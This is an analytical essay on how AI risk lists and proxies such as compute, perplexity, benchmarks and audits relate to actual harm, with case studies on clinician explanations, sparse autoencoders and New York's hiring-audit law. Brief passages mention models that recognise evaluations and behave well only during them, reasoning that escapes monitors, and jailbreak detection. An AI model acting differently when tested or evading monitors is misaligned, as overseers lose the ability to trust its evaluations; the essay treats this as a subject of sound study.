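These examples show how a mixed list could distort priorities. The most direct comparison for checking whether real lists give too much space to means comes from *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe AI models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because they still had the template's request for details. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract risks from the rest, then reduced these to 2,863 unique ones.

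Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' risks with 967 risks from an earlier version of MIT's repository, used to represent researchers' views, and with 869 real cases from the AI Incident Database. They sorted all three sets by MIT's seven domains. The table combines two of the domains, and the researchers' share in its first row is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
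|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity; system safety, failures and limitations | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers over-represent bias and technical limitations relative to the incidents and barely mention malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. Researchers' coverage of malicious use is closer to its share of incidents, but they mention misinformation about half as often as it occurs in the incidents. They over-represent social and environmental harms, privacy and security, and overreliance. Rao and colleagues consider the attention to social harms forward-looking, because such harms develop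 slowly and journalists find them hard to trace.

"Lack of transparency or interpretability" makes up less than 1% of the developers' risks, less than 1% of the incidents and about 2.6% of the researchers' risks. These small shares are some evidence against the idea that talk of transparency crowds harms out of mixed lists. The clearest gap is between the two groups' lists and the frequency of fraud.

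The comparison is weaker evidence about how much harm opacity causes, because GPT-4o was instructed to put each incident in one domain "without overlap". If an opaque model misdiagnoses a patient, the case will probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", because the news report describes the wrong diagnosis. Opacity could have contributed to many incidents that GPT-4o put in other domains.

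The shares also don't measure severity. An incident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts as much as one in which a Google image search showed a Barbie doll as the first female "CEO". The developers' shares are based on all 37,401 mentions of risks, including copies, so a paragraph that hundreds of developers pasted into their model cards counts hundreds of times.

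Many of the developers' entries describe properties without stating a harm. One risk listed for a text-to-video model is "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to a fraudulent video call, a fake political speech or a harmless film. Rao and colleagues recommend that risk descriptions at least specify the situation in which harm might occur. Readers could then begin to estimate how much the risk matters.

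### How experts rank the risks

Researchers can ask experts about severity directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains of MIT's repository. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030.

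The list of risks is mixed, but the scale covers only harms. The scale's ten areas include physical harm, financial loss, civil rights and privacy, but not opacity. An expert who thought opacity was serious therefore had to consider what harm it would lead to.

These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments carry on as they are. The last column gives the role of each.

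| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Property |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Risk source |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Event |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | Harm, and a source of others |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Event |

Lack of transparency is not among them, nor is it among the five risks that experts most often chose when they could name up to three that concerned them most. But the experts did not rank harms above causes in general, because a property and a risk source are at the top of the table. Competition between AI companies does not kill anyone directly, so experts presumably rated it as severe because it could lead companies to release unsafe systems. Some of the resulting damage would also count under other headings.

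In their written comments, experts treated opacity differently. One did not consider lack of transparency a serious risk "in itself", because other risks on the list better captured its consequences, and so gave it a low but nonzero chance of harm. Another wrote that black boxes had already caused deaths, including through misdiagnosis. A third chose it as a top concern because, without interpretability, people cannot tell whether a model is lying to them. The first expert avoided double counting, while the second included deaths that could also count under "lack of capability or robustness", so averaging their answers combines two different quantities.

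The danger of adding up such ratings is easy to see in the study's main result. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those were 18 separate and independent dangers, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A single epidemic could therefore contribute to the estimates in both rows, and to the estimate for competitive dynamics if a company had rushed the system's release.

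Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic measures to reduce them. That includes lack of transparency, so its low ranking doesn't mean experts consider it harmless. Experts may also overestimate the chance of catastrophe in general. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

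### From rankings to budgets

The survey might seem to show that effort has gone to the means of preventing harm. Of the 272 experts on the panel, 163 (60%) said they knew about lack of transparency, the most common area of expertise. Only 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, one of the most severe risks.

But expertise is a poor measure of spending. The experts chose their own areas, as many as they liked. Somebody who studies how to detect lies inside a model and somebody who writes disclosure rules for banks could both tick "lack of transparency". More people would also naturally know about a means that serves many ends than about any one of those ends, just as more engineers understand electricity than understand pacemakers. And the people who know most about weapons may work for governments that don't let them answer surveys.

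A severity ranking also can't determine how to divide a budget. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000 advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Double counting makes that rule fail on a mixed list, but it can also fail on a list of only harms. Suppose one risk harms 100 of a hospital's patients a year and another harms 10. If $100,000 would save one patient from the first and five from the second, the hospital should spend its next $100,000 on the smaller risk.

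The survey had no questions about which measures would work, what they would cost or how easily each risk could be reduced. The closest evidence is the comparison between the two scenarios. With pragmatic measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe falls by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities (to 12%) and competitive dynamics (to 7%). This could mean that those risks are easier to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues caution that high estimates also have more room to fall. The experts may also have imagined different measures, because the survey described them only as pragmatic and cost-effective.

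*A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, by Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, separates the question "Which are highest priority?" from the question of how organisations are responding to AI risks. Neither the catalogue nor the survey answers the second question. They contain no data on spending, staff hours or projects that lost out to others, so they can't show that a mixed list has moved money from a better use to a worse one.

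The experts' ranking of risks doesn't determine how a company spends its safety budget. A company could adopt the ranking exactly, with weapons and cyberattacks near the top, and still spend the whole budget on documentation if it chose to respond to every risk that way.

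## What mixed lists do to measurement

A company that spent its whole safety budget on documentation could still report excellent results if it counted the models that had documents. The figure would be accurate but a poor measure of safety. Social scientists would say it lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures.

### Constructs and their stand-ins

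In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply this idea to computer systems. A construct is something people want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer it from what they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong.

One of their examples comes from American healthcare, where models pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The programmes are for patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models pick those predicted to cost the most. Costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. When Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, only 18% of the patients it picked were Black. A hospital that checked only how well the model predicted costs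 would have found nothing wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Four of the aspects are especially useful for AI:

- Content validity: the measure covers all of the construct and nothing else. Costs fail because they also reflect access to care.
- Convergent validity: the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. This proves little if they share a flaw. Two tools that predict crime from arrests will agree with each other even if the police arrest the wrong people.
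- Discriminant validity: the measure does not track some other construct by accident.
- Predictive validity: the measure predicts related facts that did not go into it. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs turned out to differ in health.

A measure must also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next.

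Many tests of language models have not passed these checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, from six leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". Reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, so these shares are approximate.

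Mixed lists make it harder to define what a test measures. Because "transparency" has several meanings, one team may count published documents and another may test whether users understand a model's output, and both can call the result a transparency score.

### Installing a control, achieving a property, reducing harm

The hospital with the triage model could measure its new explanation screen in three ways. The figures in the table are invented, and the last row continues the earlier example of Project A.

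| What staff measure | Result | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a control exists | 40 of 40 workstations display the reasons for each score | The hospital installed the tool |
| Whether a property holds | In a test, nurses correctly explain 8 scores out of 10 | Nurses can understand the reasons |
| Whether harm falls | The hospital misses 19 patients a year instead of 20 | Possibly nothing, because the change is so small |

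The hospital can easily report the top row as if it were the bottom one. The IT department reports that all the workstations have the screen, so the risk manager marks the register's entry for "lack of explainability" as resolved. The board then counts the resolved entries and announces that the hospital has reduced the risk that AI poses to patients. Nobody has lied, but the resolved entry shows only that the screens were installed, not that patients are safer.

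This was possible because the register recorded a missing control as if it were a harm. If the entry had been "nurses overlook wrong scores", the manager would have needed to know how many they overlook before marking it as resolved. NIST's MEASURE items allow the same mistake, since an evaluator can assess explainability without counting missed patients.

Harm is often the hardest of the three to measure. If nurses have a 60% chance of noticing each of 50 errors, the standard deviation of the number they notice is about 3.5:

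√(50 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 3.5

A rise from 30 to 31 is therefore no evidence that the screen helped, and a fall to 28 would not show that it made things worse. A rise to 40 would be much harder to attribute to luck.

Measuring the control and the property is still worthwhile, because the results can explain why harm has not fallen. If the screens work but nurses fail the test, the explanations need rewriting. If nurses pass the test but overlook just as many errors on the ward, they may be too busy to read the screen.

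### What an average hides

A benchmark of trustworthiness may score a model on robustness, privacy and fairness and then average the results. The robustness score might be the share of badly typed questions that the model still answers correctly, the privacy score the share of attempts to extract personal data that fail, and the fairness score a measure of how similar the model's error rates are across groups. In this invented example, a developer updates a model:

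| Version | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 99 | 85 | 88 |
| New | 89 | 96 | 85 | 90 |

The average rises by two points, even though attempts to extract personal data now succeed four times in 100 instead of once. Averaging gives a point of robustness the same weight as a point of privacy, and the developer may never have considered whether that is reasonable. Whether the average rises also depends on the scale. If the developer had scored privacy by the ratio of the model's leaks to a rival's, the same update could have lowered the average.

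xAI's results for its Grok models show that this can happen with real tests. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, lying on the MASK benchmark fell from 43% to 27%, while violations under prompts that encourage misuse rose from 16% to 32%. xAI reports the two results separately, which is fortunate, because their average is the same for both models:

- Grok 4: (43 + 16) ÷ 2 = 29.5%
- Grok 4.20: (27 + 32) ÷ 2 = 29.5%

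Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that nothing had changed.

Composite scores are common. In 61% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the definition of the phenomenon combined several parts. They recommend measuring each part separately, but accept that combining several measures of one concept can help if no single measure is adequate. For example, averaging five tests of arithmetic reduces the effect of a few badly written questions. Scores for privacy and fairness, however, measure different things, even if a framework lists both as characteristics of trustworthy AI.

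A developer that needs a single verdict could set a minimum for each score, so that better robustness couldn't make up for leaking medical records. A hospital could also convert the scores into a common unit, such as patients harmed, but it would need evidence for each conversion.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

The 2024 meta-analysis *Safetywashing* raised the problem of discriminant validity for safety research by comparing dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both capability and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get higher safety scores, and present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

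A correlation of 0.9 shows how little room there may be for anything else. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in safety scores that a straight-line prediction from capability would account for:

0.9² = 0.81

Only 19% would remain for safety work, differences between the companies' methods, and chance.

*Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research as goals that researchers can separate empirically from general advances in capability. This definition works well for deciding what deserves a safety budget, since companies will improve capabilities anyway, but less well for deciding whether people are safer. For example, a triage model that makes fewer errors is more capable and also misses fewer patients. A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities is therefore poor evidence of *extra* safety work, but its scores may still predict harm.

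The question also applies outside safety research. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks.

### A transparency score that claims only transparency

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) avoids much of this trouble by measuring disclosure and calling it transparency. It scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, one indicator in the earlier editions was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. A company that paid badly could satisfy it by publishing the figure, which is correct for a measure of transparency but would be a flaw in a measure of workers' welfare.

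Publishing wages can also intrude on workers' privacy, a harm that the index is not designed to weigh. A company could probably avoid this by publishing average pay instead, but only someone who keeps transparency separate from its effects would think to check whether it does.

The 13 companies in the 2025 edition scored an average of 40 out of 100, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM came first, and xAI and Midjourney came last. In October 2023, ten companies averaged 37. The three-point difference doesn't show that the industry has become more open, because the 2025 edition includes different companies and Stanford CRFM made several indicators stricter.

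The index is also a composite, so two companies with a score of 40 may disclose entirely different things. This matters less than it does for a trustworthiness score, because every indicator in the index concerns disclosure. A researcher who wants to know about one subject, such as training data, should still look at the individual indicators.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) tracks how well 13 organisations publicly document their models' impacts, rather than how much harm those models cause. A company that investigated and published 500 injuries would have documented more than a company that never looked for any. To find out which company's models hurt more people, researchers would need to count injuries the same way at both.

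### Training compute as a proxy for danger

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify general-purpose models that may be dangerous on a large scale. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. A common estimate for language models is six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would therefore just cross the line:

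6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

Compute is several steps from harm. More compute tends to make a model more capable, a capable model may help someone launch an attack, and the attack may hurt people. But a developer can estimate compute before training, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. The law also allows for errors. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

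The main weakness of compute thresholds is that better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 adds in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that many of the models used far fewer and that some were among the most capable available. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.

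Lowering the threshold would help only for a time. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations to reach would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep comparing the threshold with what models below it can do.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that takes better algorithms into account. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

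loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as a random guess among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. Developers measure them after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

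Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity does have some convergent validity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. A formula using each model's perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But among models with the same perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models:

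6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 0.52

If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for those models, especially if companies put all their effort into the other stages of training once a limit applied.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, including that loss does not capture what models learn in reinforcement learning. The table takes OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index from reports by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心.

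| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A model with a high loss is therefore not necessarily weak, although a low loss does suggest that a model is at least fairly capable.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse, since customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a company had chosen an unusual tokeniser,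 the software that splits text into tokens, to make its loss look worse. Making a model do worse on a capability index is harder, because the company must either weaken its product or lie about it.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. 机器之心 reports the evidence, which comes from four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, improved with the strength of the pretrained model:

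- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

This is the kind of correlation that *Safetywashing* warned about. Stronger pretraining may make models behave better, or it may help them recognise a test and behave well during it. Fable 5.2 also scored highest on awareness of being evaluated. Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary.

OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Perplexity could therefore be a useful proxy for this danger, even though it is a poor measure of overall ability.

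The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the argument over a single limit. Pachocki also proposes other measurements and, as Larsen and colleagues note, acknowledges the omission of advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues support a limit anyway, because they think slowing down is urgent and companies could add further measures later. According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. All of these still measure properties, although evading a monitor is closer to harm than predicting text is.

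The choice of proxy can change the conclusion. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from text in OpenAI's own codebase that the company's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability indices show no similar acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output. Until someone tests it, a regulator who looked only at loss would think that progress had accelerated far more than one who looked only at the indices.

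### Checking a proxy against outcomes

A proxy is justified when the harm is too rare or too slow to count, as with the disasters that AI companies want to prevent. It is harder to justify when the harm is common and someone could count it. In either case, the people who rely on a proxy can check it in four steps:

1. Write down how a change in the proxy would lead to a change in harm.
2. Measure both in the same cases, and compare groups separately. This is how Obermeyer and colleagues found that patients with equal predicted costs did not have equal health.
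3. Change the proxy deliberately and see whether the outcome changes too.
4. Repeat the check after people start to receive rewards or penalties for the proxy.

To carry out the third step without waiting years for enough errors, the hospital could collect from several hospitals 500 past cases in which the model had scored a seriously ill patient too low. One group of nurses would see the scores with reasons, and another would see them without. If both groups noticed about 60% of the errors, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than six percentage points between them, assuming that each judgement is independent, so a rise to 80% with reasons would be a clear difference. The hospital would then have to confirm the result on a real ward, where nurses have less time.

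Researchers can't test every step from a model's properties to a pandemic or a loss of control, but they can test some of the earlier steps. For example, they could test whether models with lower loss break into more simulated hospital networks when the defenders also use AI. If not, loss is a poor proxy for that danger. Even if they do, researchers still have to estimate how many criminals would get access to such a model and how many patients an attack would hurt.

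How accurate a proxy needs to be depends on what people use it for. The EU can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, because a harmless model above the threshold means some extra time and paperwork for its developer. The same threshold would be a bad reason to exempt every model below it from testing, since one dangerous model among them could do far more damage than the tests would cost.

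## Cases where effort may have gone to the means

A hospital can vary the explanations its nurses see and count the errors they miss to test whether explanations prevent harm. Researchers have run such experiments on explanations for clinicians and on labels for AI-generated text. Governments have gone beyond experiments by requiring audits of hiring software and building a welfare model around responsible-AI guidance. Many of the results are disappointing, but poor design or a lack of enforcement can cause that, and people may have chosen a safeguard for reasons unrelated to a list that mixes properties, controls and harms.

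### Five conditions for misdirection

We can say that a list or law sent effort to the wrong place if all of these are true:

1. A framework or law treats a means as a goal.
2. People spend effort on that means.
3. Somebody measures the outcome that the means is supposed to improve.
4. The outcome does not improve.
5. Documents show that the list drove the choice.

The fifth condition distinguishes bad choices caused by a list from other bad choices. Suppose the hospital with the triage model chooses the explanation screen and misses as many patients as before. If minutes show that managers turned down the second reader because the screen earned points under three headings, the list caused the bad choice. It did not if they took the screen because the supplier included it for free.

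The fourth condition also requires more than an experiment that finds no clear improvement, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. It matters how large a benefit the results can rule out.

### Explanations for clinicians

Regulators have recommended that medical AI systems explain their outputs so that clinicians can catch the systems' mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians do this in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

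Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image the model had relied on. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
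|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that the biased model cost, and that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. At the top of that range, explanations would have undone nearly two thirds of the damage:

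7.2 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 0.64

The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that explanations protect patients from a biased model, but it can't rule out a useful benefit.

The explanations contained the information clinicians needed. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour concluded that researchers need better tools to communicate a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand.

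Other experiments have had similar results. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with a model's predictions, and then with explanations as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers this experiment and rates only eight studies, about 16% of its sample, as having a low risk of bias.

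Two more of those eight measured mainly what people thought of the explanations. In one, 118 non-experts compared three kinds of explanation by how well they understood, trusted and liked them. In the other, 97 clinicians reported high trust in explanations that highlight parts of an image. Trust is a poor measure of accuracy, since the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment would have been more accurate if they had trusted the biased model less.

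*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that makes clinicians follow advice more often will raise their accuracy in such cases, so we can't tell from this result whether explanations help them catch the AI's errors.

The first condition is partly met here. NIST's framework lists explainability beside safety, but the regulators treated explanations as a means of reducing errors. The third is met because researchers measured accuracy, though on written cases rather than patients. The fourth is met only loosely because the confidence interval is wide. The studies provide little evidence of how much effort hospitals spend on explanations. The fifth condition is unmet because the researchers decided what the clinicians saw, so no hospital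 in these experiments chose an explanation over something better.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing, partly so that people can notice when a model deceives them. By 2025 they had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept a person would recognise.

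Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare these features with. So in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether the features were useful for a task people already care about. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

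The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The main alternative to the autoencoder was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's internal activity at one layer. On the new examples, the probe scored about 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one.

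Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature did worse than the probe. Those that used five or more nearly matched it, but they did worse on new kinds of examples than on familiar ones. The team had predicted the opposite because it expected a detector built from a few clear concepts to pick up fewer accidental patterns.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team cleaned the data, and because this also helped the linear probe, the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such patterns about as well.

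Part of the trouble may have been that researchers often judged autoencoders by a proxy measure, how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activity from a few features. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels warn that this may not predict performance on the tasks people care about. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

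Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had put somewhat too much effort into sparse autoencoders. They gave their own work on the method a lower priority and planned to explore other topics, such as models that researchers deliberately train to deceive. They still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for investigating strange behaviour in models.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test was poor. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe, because the test depends on whether detectors generalise better when they use only a few concepts. A member of the team replied that the decision was also based on failures at several other tasks and on known defects, such as missing features. Marks accepted that many of these reasons were sound, but thought that some counted against interpretability in general. If an ordinary classifier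 can do the task, people may need less insight into the model than they assumed.

This looks like effort spent on a means, but it fails the fifth condition more clearly than the other cases do. The team says it hoped autoencoders would reveal a model's concepts completely and so transform the rest of interpretability. Its account doesn't mention a framework that listed interpretability as a goal. The third condition is only half met, because detecting harmful requests is a control and nobody measured whether fewer people came to harm. Once the team had tested the method on a practical task, it moved its effort elsewhere within months, which is what an organisation should do when a means works less well than hoped.

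### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best example of a law that treats a means as a goal. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

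impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply with it by publishing the number. Other laws may still forbid the discrimination. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces Local Law 144, likewise puts a missing audit first among the problems it invites people to report on its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

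In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for these documents as a job seeker would. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes at a time. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, including a few that employers supplied.

A missing report does not show that an employer broke the law. Perhaps the employer does not use such a tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, which covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision. Of 26 employers who answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

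The audits that employers did publish looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market do worse than that, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Auditing Work* drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and found that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

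*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger collection of 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier figure but is compatible with it, because an audit reports many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%.

Even the good ratios are hard to interpret, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an audit covers 100 applicants known to belong to one group, of whom the tool selected 40, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%. The reported ratio is 0.8. If another 100 applicants did not state their race and all belonged to the first group, that group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 40 to 140 out of 200:

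- lowest ratio: (40 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4
- highest ratio: (140 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.5 = 1.4

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which is unlikely. If the missing applicants resemble the others, the share falls to 28%. At least one auditor tested a tool on made-up applicants with randomly generated scores, so the test could not show how the tool treats real people.

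In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

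DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to research why so few people complain. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which carries out the audits the law requires and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

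The first two conditions are clearly met, because the law requires audits and employers have paid for them. The third is not, because students, academics and officials counted documents and checked their quality, but nobody has measured whether employers now discriminate less. Without that measurement, nobody can judge the fourth condition either. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which may supply some of the missing evidence. The study would be more useful for this question if it also covered the applicants whom the tools reject.

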